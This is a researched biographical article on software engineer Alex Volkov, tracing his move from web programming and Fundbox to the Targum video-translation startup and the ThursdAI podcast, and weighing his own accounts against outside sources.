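# Alex Volkov's career: from software engineer and Targum founder to AI evangelist at Weights and Biases

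## Software work before Targum and the move into AI, to the end of 2022

Alex Volkov is a software engineer who hosts ThursdAI, a weekly AI news show, and works as an AI evangelist at Weights and Biases, whose software records and compares machine-learning work. An AI evangelist teaches developers to use a company's AI tools and promotes them through talks, demonstrations and writing. Before that, he spent most of his career as a web programmer with no connection to AI, then ran Targum, a video-translation service he built alone.

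Most of the detail about Volkov's early career comes from Volkov himself, mainly in two accounts. The first is a thread, *Altryne 2022 recap, 10 AI driven projects, a few twitter success stories*, which he posted under his online name, Altryne, in the first days of 2023 and which dates nearly every project. The second is a 2024 interview, *Becoming an AI Evangelist*, for MLOps Community, a network of engineers who run machine-learning systems. He was franker about his reasons in the interview, but he was speaking from memory more than a year later, and the order of events is less exact.

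### Web programming and Extensionizr

Volkov told the interviewer that he was self-taught and "really bad at math". He lived in Israel for most of his adult life and learned his trade there, first on the front end (the part of a website that runs in the user's browser) and then on the back end (the servers behind it), which made him a full-stack engineer. He also did product work and design. The biography accompanying the interview lists 20 years of full-stack engineering. Two weeks later, in his newsletter, ThursdAI (2024), he counted 15 years in software. The difference may depend on what he counts as the start.

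He also said that, years before he moved into AI, he read Twitter to learn about new tools before his colleagues did. He would agree to give a talk on a subject he knew nothing about, then make himself the expert by the day of the talk.

His best-known tool from this period is Extensionizr, which creates the starting files for a Chrome extension, a small program that adds a function to Google's browser. Chrome requires each extension to have a fixed structure, including a manifest file that declares what the extension is and which permissions it needs. A developer picked a type of extension, chose the permissions and got a working skeleton, in 15 seconds according to its slogan. Wolkov (2012), using an earlier spelling of his surname, explained in *extensionizr* that he had grown tired of creating the same file structure over and over. He put 90% of the tool together from other people's open-source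 code, took the idea from Jonathan Verrecchia's similar tool Initializr, and made it run entirely in the browser, with no server. A MalwareTips forum post, *extensionizr chrome extensions boilerplate creator*, links the code to the altryne account on GitHub, a code-sharing site, so Wolkov and Volkov are the same person.

Other developers used it, and Hongkiat's *How to Create Chrome Extensions from Scratch* recommended it as the best generator of its kind. The site has since disappeared, according to a developer on Product Hunt, a site for announcing new software, who remembered using it in college. It produced extensions in Manifest V2, a format the Chrome Web Store had replaced with V3, although Wolkov had promised in his notes to keep up with such changes.

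### Nine and a half years at Fundbox

Volkov said in the thread that he had spent 9.5 years at Fundbox, so he joined around mid-2013, when the company was about a year old. Fundbox lends to small American businesses. Its first product, according to Globes' *Israeli fintech co Fundbox lays off 150*, advanced money against invoices that customers would pay only 60 or 90 days later. The company later added credit lines and loans of up to $100,000 for borrowers with too little financial history for a bank.

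Fundbox, a sponsor of PyCon Israel 2018, described its technology on the conference's website. Its technical centre was in Tel Aviv, its back end ran on many small services written in Python, and its web interface used Angular and React. Fundbox also advertised its machine-learning models, so Volkov had colleagues who worked on machine learning, but he did not, and said of the field that the "whole world was so far from me".

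He began as a front-end engineer, became a full-stack engineer, led teams, and then held director posts, in product and in marketing by his account. Shortly before the pandemic he moved to Denver and worked remotely. At some point he gave up management and went back to being an individual contributor, someone who does technical work and manages nobody. *Alex Volkov*, a 2026 speaker profile from the conference organiser AI Engineer, confirms that he spent "nearly a decade" at the company, but he is the only source for the job titles.

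Management was part of Volkov's dissatisfaction at Fundbox. Making sure that other people got things done "wasn't my vibe", he told MLOps Community, but stepping back down did not give him what he wanted either. His larger complaint was that he had nobody to talk to about the work. The people he admired on Twitter worked in developer relations on Google's Chrome team and travelled to give talks to programmers. Fundbox had no such job because it had no API, the interface that would have let outside programmers build on its product. He thought the product was good, but nobody he knew online cared about it. When work went remote, he lost the office as well. He ran internal hackathons for a while, but after eight or nine years he was bored, and he said that whatever he stood to gain from his shares was well in the past.

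So he looked around, and for about three months he was interested in cryptocurrency. Then he came across DALL-E, OpenAI's system for making pictures from written descriptions. He already used Copilot, an AI tool that completes lines of code, but it only sped up work he could do himself. DALL-E let him make pictures even though he could not draw.

### Models, weights and the release of Stable Diffusion

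An AI model is a large mathematical function that turns one thing into another, such as a sentence into a picture. Its behavior depends on its weights, which are millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts a little at a time until the outputs are good. The code that combines these numbers may be short, but it is useless without them, and anyone who has only the code must pay to train the model again. A company can therefore keep the weights on its own servers and sell access, as OpenAI did with DALL-E, or it can make an open release, publishing the weights so that anyone can download and run the model.

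Stable Diffusion, an image-generating model like DALL-E, took the second route. One part, with 123 million weights, turns the user's words into numbers. A second part, with 860 million, starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by those numbers, until a picture is left. To reduce computation, the second part works on a compressed version of the image, an eighth of the size along each side, and a third part expands the result. This lets the model run on a single graphics card with 10 gigabytes of memory, according to the developers' notes in Ecosyste.ms' *Stable Diffusion web UI*.

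Patrick Esser of the company Runway and Robin Rombach of LMU Munich led the work. Stability AI, the company behind the release, at first gave the weights only to researchers, as it explained in its *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*, and released them to everybody on 22 August 2022. That day, Open Future's *Stable Diffusion text to image generator released under an open license* (2022) reported that the model would run on most recent consumer hardware. This was too optimistic, because the graphics card had to be powerful enough, as the programmer Simon Willison noted in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* (2022), and many people did not own one with 10 gigabytes of memory. Willison also wrote that, in contrast to DALL-E, "they released the whole thing".

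### The projects of August to December 2022

Volkov's first AI project came two weeks before that release. It was a Chrome extension for users of DALL-E, a closed model. He dated it to 9 August, though the store gives 8 August for the latest version. The Chrome Web Store page for *DALL-E prompt helper* lists more than 270 keywords for styles, moods, camera angles and lighting, which users could add to a description to get a better picture. Users with their own access to GPT-3, then OpenAI's text model, also got suggestions as they typed. The extension also had a dark mode, a button to download all the pictures at once, and a way to send results to other programs. It has 554 users, according to the store.

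By Volkov's account, DALL-E began charging two days after he released his add-on, which was useful only to people with access to the DALL-E website. He had meanwhile noticed people posting about Stable Diffusion, and he joined the chat server where Stability AI was testing it.

Volkov later described the August release as "a weight file" and "barely some python code". Researchers could work with that, but most people wanted a simple interface, and Volkov had built interfaces for a living. He joined other developers in making a web interface for the model, which he called the first "nice looking" one. In the thread he dated both the release and the interface to 28 August, but the model was released on the 22nd, and Ecosyste.ms dates the creation of the project's code repository to the 24th. The 28th is more likely the day he announced his part in it.

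Volkov worked on the project only briefly. It became popular, he left for a holiday he had already booked, and others carried on. He wrote that he felt he had helped it towards its 4,500 stars (GitHub users' bookmarks, a rough measure of interest), and he thanked a developer called hlky and others for continuing the work. By November 2024 the project, renamed sygil-webui, had 7,875 stars and listed two other people as its main developers. Star counts don't measure what one early contributor added, and Volkov did not claim much.

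The interface still needed a strong graphics card, so he also wrapped it in a notebook for Google Colab, a service that runs code on Google's computers from a browser page. The notebook installed the software and started the interface. He called it a one-click install, but according to SourcePulse's *sd-webui-colab*, users first had to download the weights file themselves and put it in a particular folder of their Google Drive. That was still little work for somebody without a suitable computer, and Volkov recalled that many people wrote to thank him. The notebook received 501 stars. He later marked it as deprecated, warning that it would probably fail to load and that better ones existed.

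On 22 September he previewed myai.art, another Chrome extension, which was meant to be the basis of an AI art startup. He was paying for people's use of it himself, and wrote that they could use it until his credits ran out. He had no idea how to make money from it. To attract sign-ups, he spent three days building a Twitter bot, @vidtranslator, which drew far more interest than the extension and grew into Targum.

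After OpenAI released ChatGPT, Volkov spent time on it that he admitted he should have spent adding features to Targum. On 3 December he had a bot running on the messaging service Telegram that let people talk to ChatGPT, search Google and make pictures with Stable Diffusion in the same chat. OpenAI did not yet sell programmers access to ChatGPT (Volkov recalled in ThursdAI that this began in March 2023), so the bot must have relied on some unofficial route. On 15 December, at a hackathon run by the speech-recognition company AssemblyAI, he built a second Telegram bot that people could speak to and that would play almost any character they named. A day later, when Twitter was blocking links to its rival Mastodon, he wrote a small tool, unrelated to AI, to get round the block. Twitter soon dropped the policy.

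He summed this up as "10 or so" AI projects in six months. The thread lists eight in a little under five months, counting @vidtranslator and Targum separately.

Volkov could build with Stable Diffusion because its weights were public. Training the model had taken an academic research group, donated computing power and a very large collection of images, and a front-end engineer who was bad at maths could not have contributed. Once the weights were released, the remaining problems were installation, interfaces, hosting and connecting programs to one another, and he had worked on similar problems for years. He credited the Stability AI community with teaching him to turn models into products, and wrote that he would not have learned it otherwise. By the time OpenAI openly released its speech-recognition model Whisper in September, he already knew how to use released weights.

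Volkov also built the DALL-E extension and the ChatGPT bot quickly, even though they relied on closed models. The open release of Stable Diffusion changed who controlled the product. Once he had the file, nobody could start charging him for the model, though he still had to find a machine to run it on. Every other programmer had access to the same file, too. By the end of the year, a rival interface by a developer known as Automatic1111 had overtaken the one Volkov worked on, and better notebooks had replaced his.

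### How he left Fundbox

Volkov did all of this while still working at Fundbox, and he has described his exit in three ways. In the thread, he wrote that his last day fell just before the end of 2022 and that he was "embarking on a new journey" with Targum, which he had decided to found in November. He did not mention a layoff there, but in the interview he said the company had cut staff, starting with its longest-serving employees. He called it "a blessing in disguise" and said he then opened the startup. In the newsletter of March 2024, he wrote that he "decided to leave" a 15-year career in software.

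On 25 October 2022, Globes reported that Fundbox had told 150 of its 360 employees that day that they would be laid off, subject to a hearing. CTech's *Fintech unicorn Fundbox fires 40% of workforce* added that half of them were in Israel and half in the United States, where Volkov worked.

That date makes the thread and the interview easier to reconcile. Fundbox announced the cuts in late October, Volkov settled on Targum in November, and his last day came in late December. The two-month gap is plausible because American federal law requires 60 days' notice of many mass layoffs, and 60 days from 25 October is 24 December, though there is no direct evidence that this rule set his leaving date. The suggestion that the startup began with the layoff still does not fit, because he had previewed myai.art a month before the announcement and released @vidtranslator three weeks before it. The layoff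 may have pushed him to commit to a company, but he was already trying to start one.

His remark about the longest-serving employees has no outside support. Prashant Fuloria, the chief executive, told staff that Fundbox had hired too fast over the previous two years and needed to return to its pre-pandemic size. Globes reported that the company would also cut back on unproven new products. Neither explanation concerns veterans in particular, and neither outlet broke the cuts down by length of service or named anyone below top management. In the interview, Volkov changed his wording from "after they laid me off" to "after the laid off happened". He was probably one of the 150, though he may have left by agreement during the cuts.

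The decision he described in the newsletter is probably a different one, because he placed it after the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, more than two months after he left Fundbox. In the interview he said that he switched careers about a year after discovering AI, and that he no longer wrote and maintained code for a living. Counting from the summer of 2022, that puts the switch around the summer of 2023, when he was losing interest in building Targum and giving more of his time to the show.

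## Building Targum, from a Twitter bot to a paid service

OpenAI released its speech-recognition model Whisper on 21 September 2022, and within two weeks Volkov had a Twitter bot that used it to translate videos. He was already working on myai.art, his AI art extension, when he tried Whisper on a video from Ukraine that he wanted to understand. He comes from a Russian-speaking part of the country and, as he told MLOps Community, is not a native speaker of Ukrainian.

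Whisper turned the speech into English text, which Volkov added to the video as subtitles. Setting this up took him about five hours. He posted the result on Twitter, where it "blew up", and he realised that a program could do every step without him. He shut himself away and wrote one, @vidtranslator, which he dates to 4 October. The work took three days and three nights according to his thread, and a weekend according to the interview.

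Volkov also gives different reasons for building the bot in the two accounts. In the thread, he says he wanted something that would draw sign-ups for myai.art, and he does not mention the Ukrainian clip. In the interview, he says he built the bot because the clip had done well. Both can be true, since he had a startup to promote and had just seen what people would share. He thinks he was the first to translate videos on Twitter automatically, but nobody else has confirmed it.

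### How the bot translated a video

The bot's code is public on Hugging Face, a site where developers share and demonstrate AI models. Volkov's notes on each change, in Hugging Face's *Commit History*, show most of the steps.

The bot first had to download the clip. Volkov used yt-dlp, a free program that downloads videos from many websites. Such programs break whenever a site changes how it delivers video, so they need constant updating. In the file list for *vidtranslator* on Hugging Face, the downloading code is 50% longer than the main program, and Volkov's last change to the project was updating yt-dlp to a newer version.

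Whisper then processed the sound in 30-second segments, converting each into a spectrogram, a grid of numbers giving the strength of every pitch at every moment. One half of the model condenses the grid, and the other writes text a fragment at a time, based on the sound and the text it has already written. Before Whisper starts, the program sets the language of the speech, which Whisper can also detect, and whether to transcribe the speech in that language or translate it into English. Whisper also marks when each phrase begins and ends, so a program can turn its output directly into subtitles.

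Whisper comes in several sizes, and the larger ones make fewer mistakes but need more memory and time. Volkov added a setting for choosing between them and later switched to a version he described as "supposedly" faster.

Next, the bot used ffmpeg, a free video-processing program, to burn in the subtitles. This draws the words into the picture itself, so they appear wherever the video plays and nobody has to switch them on. The bot therefore needed a font containing every character it might have to draw. Volkov first chose Poppins, found that it had no Korean characters, and added Helvetica World. He also put a watermark on the videos, which would have advertised the service whenever somebody copied a clip. Finally, the bot posted the finished video as a reply on Twitter.

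Little of this technology was new, and most of the difficulty was in connecting the parts. Volkov swore repeatedly at Gradio, the software that provided the demonstration's web page. He later made a series of changes to try to export the subtitles in a format other programs could read, with notes such as "LORD please have mercy" and "Stupid solutions are required".

Whisper's built-in translation goes only into English. GitHub's *Whisper WebUI*, a page for an unrelated subtitle tool, lists two ways to reach other languages, which are to pass the finished subtitles to NLLB, a translation model from Meta, or to DeepL, a commercial translation service. Targum began with the same limit. An early profile by Cloudflare, the internet infrastructure company whose services Volkov used, describes Targum as translating 99 languages, the number Whisper recognises, into English, with every other language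 to follow "soon". By the pitch that Cloudflare (2023) broadcast on 19 March, Volkov was offering "something like 200" output languages.

He must therefore have added a second stage. He told MLOps Community that he had connected Whisper with "the translation model" but did not say which one. NLLB is the most likely candidate because it covers 200 languages, while DeepL then covered about 30. However, Meta's licence for NLLB does not allow commercial use, and Targum charged money.

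In his pitch, Volkov pasted in a link to a 40-second Turkish clip before he began talking, and the English version was ready by the time he had explained the business. He then asked for Arabic, which he said would take a few seconds. Such a short wait would make sense if Whisper processed the clip once and the second model translated only the text. The code history also supports this, since Volkov had added a function that took a link and returned captions in both the original language and translation.

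### From a bot to a company

The bot advertised itself because its replies appeared in public under other people's posts, whereas users of myai.art had to find and install an extension. By the end of October, according to Altryne, the bot was overtaking him in followers and its videos had millions of views. Twitter counted a view after two seconds of play, so probably far fewer people read the subtitles. Even so, the extension had a much smaller audience and was only costing him money, so he dropped it for the bot. Targum got its own website, targum.video, in November.

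Each new translation needed time on a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs models like Whisper. Hugging Face gave Volkov his first one. He then rented a more powerful one from Lambda, which rents out GPUs, and by the new year had moved down to a smaller GPU, the A10. Storage and bandwidth needs grew with the number of views, and one widely shared clip could bring many viewers at once.

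He used Cloudflare, which has data centres around the world, to serve viewers. He hosted the website on Workers, which runs a developer's code in those data centres and adds capacity as traffic rises, so he had no server to look after. Another Cloudflare service, Queues, holds jobs until the next program is ready for them, which suits a translation service because requests can arrive faster than a GPU can process them. He stored and played the videos through Stream, which he said in a statement published by Cloudflare let him "compete with YouTube's scale while being a 1-person startup". These services cost money and tied him to one supplier, but without them he would have needed staff.

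The move was hurried. He finished a demonstration on the plane to a Cloudflare conference in San Francisco, where he showed it to Michelle Zatlyn, one of the company's founders. He was shaking with fear that it would fail, but it evidently worked well enough.

On 17 November he stopped using Twitter as his main infrastructure. Amir Shevat, who had worked on Twitter's tools for developers, had advised him not to rely on a single platform. Depending on Twitter was clearly risky, since Elon Musk had bought it three weeks earlier and was dismissing much of its staff. Volkov did not explain exactly what changed, but targum.video had opened that same week and the bot kept running, so the bot most likely stopped uploading finished videos to Twitter and replied with links to the site instead. Users complained, presumably because they now had to leave Twitter to watch. The change gave Volkov control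 of the videos and a website where he could sell something. Shevat's advice soon looked good, because in February 2023 Twitter announced that it would end free access for outside programs, including bots.

### The Workers Launchpad and the pitch

Also on 17 November, Targum won a place in Cloudflare's Workers Launchpad, a programme for startups that build on Workers. Mia Wang wrote in *Announcing the first Workers Launchpad cohort and growth of the program to $2 billion* that Cloudflare had picked 25 companies from hundreds of applicants in more than 30 countries. The $2 billion in the title was the amount that 40 venture capital firms might invest across the whole programme. None of it came from Cloudflare, and no company was guaranteed a share.

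The startups had weekly sessions with Cloudflare's engineers, time with its leaders, early looks at coming products, and guidance on pricing and building a sales team, according to Wang in *Announcing Cohort #2 of the Workers Launchpad*. At the end, they pitched to investors and possible customers at an online Demo Day.

Volkov's pitch was that anybody could translate a web page by right-clicking on it, but translating video was still slow, expensive and mostly manual, except perhaps on YouTube. He described himself as twice an immigrant who had to learn a new language as an adult. He said there were no other such services and no good ones.

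In the pitch, he described three types of customer but named none. The first was individuals who wanted to know what was happening on the other side of the world. The second was video creators, some making three videos a day, who lacked the time and money to translate them all. The third was marketing departments, mostly in small and medium-sized companies, that needed videos in their customers' or colleagues' languages. Some larger companies' marketing departments were also in this group. Marketing departments would have been worth the most to an investor, but no source identifies one.

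Volkov took no investment. He told MLOps Community that he was a solo entrepreneur with no employees and that he "didn't get fundraised", which could mean that he never asked or that nobody agreed. The first seems less likely, because he had joined a programme whose main attraction was access to venture capital. Staying small meant that he had no salaries to pay, kept full control, and could close the company or let it idle without answering to shareholders. But he was also the only person who could write the software, maintain the models, answer customers and find new ones, and work on new features slowed when ChatGPT distracted him that December.

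### Testing the traffic and revenue figures

In the first days of 2023, Volkov wrote that targum.video had received 1.5 million unique visits since it opened in mid-November. That averages roughly 33,000 a day over about 46 days. In the same post, he said the site had 10,000 to 15,000 unique visitors a day and that he was "still shocked" that there were so many.

The two figures are closer than they look. The lower one was for the time of writing, and traffic could have been much heavier in the first weeks, when the bot was sending its followers to a new site. Volkov also called the 1.5 million "unique page views" at the start of the thread and "unique visits" by the end. A visitor who opens three videos in a day may count as three page views, so 12,000 visitors watching two or three videos each would produce close to 33,000 page views. Either figure would make the site busy for one that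 a single person built in his spare time. Volkov said he had checked the numbers, but no outside measurement from those weeks confirms them.

The revenue claim is much harder to believe. In spring 2023, Wang wrote that Targum had launched its platform to customers and "passed $100K MRR in just one month". MRR is monthly recurring revenue, so this would have put Targum on course for $1.2 million a year from subscriptions.

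How many subscribers that would take depends on the price, and no price list can be firmly dated to 2023. Future Tools (2023), a directory of AI products, has listed Targum since that January as a paid beta, meaning an early version still under test, but gives no price. 10Web has an undated listing with three plans:

| Plan | Monthly price | Minutes of video | Largest file | Subscribers needed for $100,000 a month |
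|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starter | $6 | 30 | 90 MB | 16,667 |
| Basic | $15 | 90 | 200 MB | 6,667 |
| Creator/Business | $50 | 300 | 500 MB | 2,000 |

AI Directory gives the same prices for the two cheaper plans and adds that Basic included a Telegram bot. SimilarLabs' *Targum* lists a free starter plan and prices of $9.99 and $29.99 for the others, but it is unreliable, since it lists downloadable subtitles in one place and says in another that users cannot download their videos. Both 10Web and SimilarLabs mention titles written by GPT-4 as a coming feature. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so both probably drew on Targum's website from that month or later, and the prices may have changed between the two listings.

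At the starter price, Targum would have needed more subscribers than the highest daily visitor count Volkov had reported in January, and most of those visitors had come to watch a free clip. With only business customers, it would have needed 2,000, which would have been hard for Volkov to find alone in a month.

The revenue of TranslateMom, a later competitor, gives some idea of what this market pays. Founded in June 2023, it also translates videos for people on Twitter, where it has more than 100,000 followers. TrustMRR's *TranslateMom*, which gets its revenue figures directly from the company's payment processor, listed 244 active subscriptions and $3,836 in monthly recurring revenue in November 2026, or nearly $16 per subscriber. The service had earned $145,189 in more than three years. If Wang was right, Targum was making over two-thirds of that total every month.

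Volkov's own conduct does not fit the figure either. He gave no revenue in his pitch to investors, who would have wanted to hear it, though he may have started charging most customers only afterwards. He took a job that November. He has never repeated the $100,000 figure in his own accounts of the company, and Cloudflare's profile of Targum does not mention revenue. Wang may have confused monthly with annual revenue, or somebody may have added a zero. Revenue of $100,000 a year would be about $8,300 a month, which would require some 530 subscribers at TranslateMom's price. That is ambitious but possible. These explanations are guesses, and without Targum's accounts the claim remains unconfirmed.

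### How Targum faded

Volkov built the user interface and the payment system alone, released the product, and then asked himself how to market it. He had no employees and no budget, so he kept posting about what he was building and learning. This brought him followers, but he enjoyed the talking more than the product, and by the summer of 2023 he had lost interest in the startup. He told MLOps Community that Targum had been his startup for about seven months, which would be until May 2023 if counted from the bot's launch.

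Targum was still running and had paying customers in November 2023, when Volkov announced his new job in the thread *Big Career News!* He said he loved having customers and being able to try out ideas on a live product, but was unsure how long he could sustain it. He was thinking of listing it on MicroAcquire, a marketplace for small startups, and asked readers for other ideas. "I just want to stop doing taxes on it," he wrote. He probably would not have written that if Targum were earning $100,000 a month, but its revenue could have fallen well below its peak by then.

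In the interview published in March 2024, he said he had added no features for six months, and he apologised to his customers. The service was still running. He does not seem to have sold it, because his profile beside the 2022 thread still lists him as Targum's founder and chief executive. The profile was updated in 2025 or later, since it also describes him as a "vibe coder", a phrase that dates only from 2025.

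Targum was especially vulnerable to neglect because it depended on other companies' websites and on download software that needed regular updates. By November 2024, the bot's public demo on Hugging Face had stopped working and showed a build error, and Volkov had not changed the code for more than a year. The paid service ran on other machines, so it may still have been working.

There is little evidence of Targum's status in 2026. Future Tools still listed it in December, but directories often keep products long after they close. *targum video*, a company profile on the site Indexator, estimated in July that the website received 909 visits a month, or about 30 a day. Outside estimates are unreliable for sites that small, but even a large error would leave the traffic far below the 10,000 or more daily visitors of early 2023. It is unconfirmed whether Targum still translates videos for paying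 customers.

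## Starting and running ThursdAI

While he was building Targum, Volkov began a weekly conversation about AI news on Twitter Spaces. A Space is a live audio room that anyone can open. Other users can join to listen, and the host decides who may speak. Volkov described the format to MLOps Community as a radio show with an audience and compared it to Clubhouse, a similar app.

By Volkov's account, he and a friend called Travis, who also tinkered with AI, were in someone else's Space around the release of GPT-4 when the host ended it. They wanted to keep talking, so they opened their own. They came back every Thursday until Travis started a company and no longer had time, and Volkov continued without him. On the first anniversary, Volkov wrote in ThursdAI that he had joined a Space "with a few friends", some of whom came and went. Both accounts could be true, since a Space can have many speakers.

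The date of the first show is less certain. Volkov told the interviewer that the first conversation was on 14 March 2023, and also that it was on a Thursday, but 14 March was a Tuesday. He may have opened the first room that Tuesday and moved to Thursdays later that week, but it is more likely that the first room was on Thursday 16 March. He said he remembered the day GPT-4 came out, which was the 14th, and he could easily have given the show the same date. The anniversary account says only that he started after the release. In 2024, 14 March did fall on a Thursday, and the date remained in use. The third-birthday notes in ThursdAI say that the show has been on air weekly "since Pi day" (14 March).

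### From building to broadcasting

Volkov had only one friend in Denver with whom he could discuss AI, and that friend was not technical. So he turned to Twitter, where he had removed politics from his feed and kept only AI. He posted what he was learning, because he learns best by explaining things in public.

His most successful posts were notes to himself, written so he could find them later. In a typical one, he said he had just put something into production and described which parts had worked. People were less interested in posts written to perform well, such as lists of tips and tricks.

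At first the show also publicized Targum. In a July 2023 transcript that Volkov published in *ThursdAI*, his display name is still "Alex Volkov - targum.video". But he was already "way more excited to share than to build", he told MLOps Community, and by the summer he enjoyed preparing the show more than anything else he did. It probably also suited him better, because each episode was finished when the room closed, while Targum's software needed upkeep every week.

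The show did not yet earn him a living. In August 2023 he asked readers to buy subscriptions so that he could get proper equipment and "make this a professional endeavor". Broadcasting became part of a salaried job that November, when Weights and Biases hired him.

One episode from that summer had little to do with AI. In late July, researchers in South Korea claimed that a material called LK-99 conducted electricity without resistance at room temperature and normal pressure. Volkov said he was not a materials scientist, but he was good at finding informed people on Twitter. He compiled a list of accounts to follow, which gained more than 1,500 followers, then invited several people from it to a Space and published a 50-minute episode. Within days he called himself "a sort of host and information hub" on the subject.

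Other laboratories soon found that LK-99 was not a superconductor. Volkov had told his audience that attempts to reproduce the result were still under way, though the episode's title called LK-99 the superconductor "that can change the world". He tried to find the people closest to a story and get them talking quickly, which works well for a new software release but is riskier when nobody taking part can yet check the claim.

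### How an episode is made

Volkov prepares for the show all week. In the MLOps Community interview, he said that when he sees something interesting on X, he replies to the post that he will cover it on the show. Every Wednesday he searches for those replies and compiles them into notes for the next day.

He wanted an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks, to do the compiling for him. He had been waiting for one since at least August 2023, when he complained in the newsletter that "we're not there yet". Six months later he still had not found or managed to build one, and was using the chore as his personal test of whether agents worked.

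By March 2026, according to ThursdAI, he was having Claude Opus, a model from Anthropic, write a summary and ten bullet points for every topic and create the web page for each episode. He had kept the same format for over a year. He still had to check the model's work. That month he asked for ten facts and got four, and when he asked for a page for the latest episode, the model overwrote the previous episode's page instead of adding a new one. He was also running a personal agent on OpenClaw, an open-source program, but in May he said on ThursdAI (2026) that he was "done" with it because it kept breaking. He had moved to a rival called Hermes.

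On the live show, Volkov talks with regular co-hosts and that week's guests. In August 2023 he began sorting the news by theme, and by the first anniversary the themes included open models, large companies' models, vision, voice, hardware and agents. The show also has a segment about his employer. In March 2026 he added "Singularity updates" for stranger stories, beginning with a program that ran its own machine-learning experiments overnight and a simulation of a fruit fly's brain.

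When a company releases a model during the broadcast, Volkov presses a "breaking news" button and the panel tries it out. On 28 May 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 halfway through the show. Volkov recounted in *ThursdAI* that the hosts read the announcement and the accompanying technical document aloud, then asked the model to build a website and a simulation of a launcher on Mars. Such quick tests are entertaining but provide little evidence of how a model performs in regular use. The hosts liked the results but agreed to wait a few days before trusting their impressions.

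The panel is more useful when its members know the subject. In March 2026, Google researchers reported a way to shrink the working memory of a running language model about sixfold with no loss of accuracy, and shares in two memory-chip makers fell. Daniel Han of Unsloth, which makes tools for training models, said on the show that the method was not necessarily better than existing open-source ones. A regular panellist known as LDJ objected that Google had compared it with an uncompressed model, when most commercial systems already compress that memory. Yam, another regular, had programmed the method himself and found the speed gain was real but came with a drawback.

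Many guests come on the show to discuss something they built. ThursdAI's *VEO3.1, Haiku 4.5, ChatGPT adult mode, Claude Skills, NVIDIA DGX spark* (2025) announced a record four interviews in a row, including one with Jessica Gallegos of Google DeepMind about its new video generator. Such guests can explain choices that outsiders would have to guess at, but they also have a product to promote, so the other panellists have to supply the criticism.

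Afterwards, Volkov publishes an edited recording and a newsletter with a summary and links, usually on the same day or the next.

### From live audio to podcast and video

A live room was inconvenient for people who were busy on Thursdays. Listeners asked for a podcast, and one wanted to play it while driving to pick up his children. Volkov resisted at first because he disliked his own voice.

He gave in during the summer of 2023. The newsletter was running by 27 July, when he announced that the show was on Apple Podcasts. That week's episode was an 18-minute summary, while the full two-hour conversation stayed on Twitter and on Zealous, a service that turned the audio into videos. In August he promised a separate podcast of uncut recordings. Sound quality was a problem. During one interview in July, Spaces removed every "s" from his speech, so he seemed to have a lisp.

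By August 2024 the podcast had moved from short summaries to recordings of an hour and a half or more, according to ThursdAI's episode list. Filmed episodes began with the Halloween show of 31 October 2024, and two weeks later Volkov told readers they could now watch the hosts "freak out in real time".

### Output and audience

The podcast had 156 episodes by mid-May 2026, about 240 hours in all, with a median length of 1 hour 38 minutes. ThursdAI published 29 episodes in the second half of 2023, 55 in 2024, 52 in 2025 according to the episode list, and 20 in the first months of 2026. In 2025 it missed only one Thursday, 28 August, and Volkov made up for it with a special in December. The longest episode, on the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, ran for almost three hours.

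Demetrios Brinkmann, who interviewed Volkov for MLOps Community, recalled him saying that he was reluctant to travel because he had a show to do every Thursday.

In the same interview Volkov said he had done the show "more than 70 times", which is too many for a weekly programme, as there had been only 47 Thursdays since 16 March 2023. He was speaking in about the first week of February 2024, since he had just bought Apple's Vision Pro headset, released on 2 February, and was still waiting for Google's Gemini Ultra, released on the 8th.

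The figure of 70 in February 2024 is too high for weekly shows alone, but he may have been counting every Space he hosted. He held extra sessions for interviews and breaking news, and wrote of "at least 4 twitter spaces" in the first week of August 2023. One extra session every two weeks would bring the total to about 70. He can't have been counting podcast episodes, because at one a week he would have reached 100 that September. He celebrated the hundredth episode on 10 April 2025, when the podcast's yearly totals added up to 99.

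Audience figures are much scarcer. One session in November 2023 had 900 live listeners, a large number for a technical discussion on a weekday, but a single session in a month of heavy AI news is weak evidence of the average. In June 2026, a directory listed ThursdAI with "5K+" free newsletter subscribers and a paid plan at $6.30 a month. The "5K+" is only a minimum, and the directory may have copied it long before. There are no published download figures for the podcast.

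Volkov's personal reach on X is larger but uneven. In April 2026 he wrote that three of his five most successful posts came from that week, when Elon Musk reposted his coverage of leaked Anthropic code. He partly attributed this to a change in how X chooses what to show people.

### Standing with other programmes

Within months, other hosts were inviting him on. In July 2023 he took part in a Space run by e2b, a company that makes tools for AI agents, where developers debated a common standard for how agents communicate. That November, eight months after ThursdAI began, he joined a discussion of OpenAI's developer day on Latent Space, a podcast and newsletter for engineers who build with AI.

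Latent Space also recommends ThursdAI to its newsletter readers, but the two programmes have close ties, so this is weaker evidence of ThursdAI's standing than an independent recommendation would be. Shawn Wang, known as swyx, co-hosts Latent Space and co-founded the AI Engineer conferences, and Volkov has broadcast with him from those conferences.

The guest list is better evidence. In early 2024 Volkov told MLOps Community that somebody like Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, would probably not come on the show, and that his guests were mostly from smaller companies and open-source groups. In May 2026, Logan Kilpatrick of Google came on to discuss the products just announced at Google I/O, the company's annual developer conference. Google DeepMind had invited ThursdAI to cover the event for the third year running. Such invitations are partly publicity for Google, but it could have chosen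 many others to cover the event.

Some of the early guests have also become far better known. In July 2023 Volkov interviewed Karan Malhotra of Nous Research, then a group of volunteers who improved open models with computing power from a sponsor. When Malhotra returned in June 2026, Nous had become a company and its Hermes agent had 181,000 stars on GitHub.

### The show in 2026

Volkov remains the main host. The regulars in 2026 include Wolfram, Yam, Nisten and LDJ, who appeared on the show as a model builder in its first summer.

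The format has loosened a little. Volkov hosted live editions from London on 9 April, with guests from OpenAI and Google DeepMind among others, and from the AI Engineer World's Fair on 2 July. The second ran for 2 hours 41 minutes. The episode of 7 May consisted of conference interviews and lasted less than an hour. In late May he put off writing the newsletter to record a video about a new dubbing tool from ElevenLabs. He had sold video translation himself three years earlier, and he was pleased that the tool preserved his swearing when it translated his speech into other languages.

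ThursdAI had an episode for every Thursday of 2026 up to 16 July, 29 in all. The last one ran for 2 hours 13 minutes and covered two very large new models, Inkling and Kimi K3, and a smaller one that could run on a phone. The episode list ends there, with no sign that the show was ending, and whether it has kept its weekly schedule since is unconfirmed.

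## The evangelist's job at Weights and Biases, from 2023 to 2026

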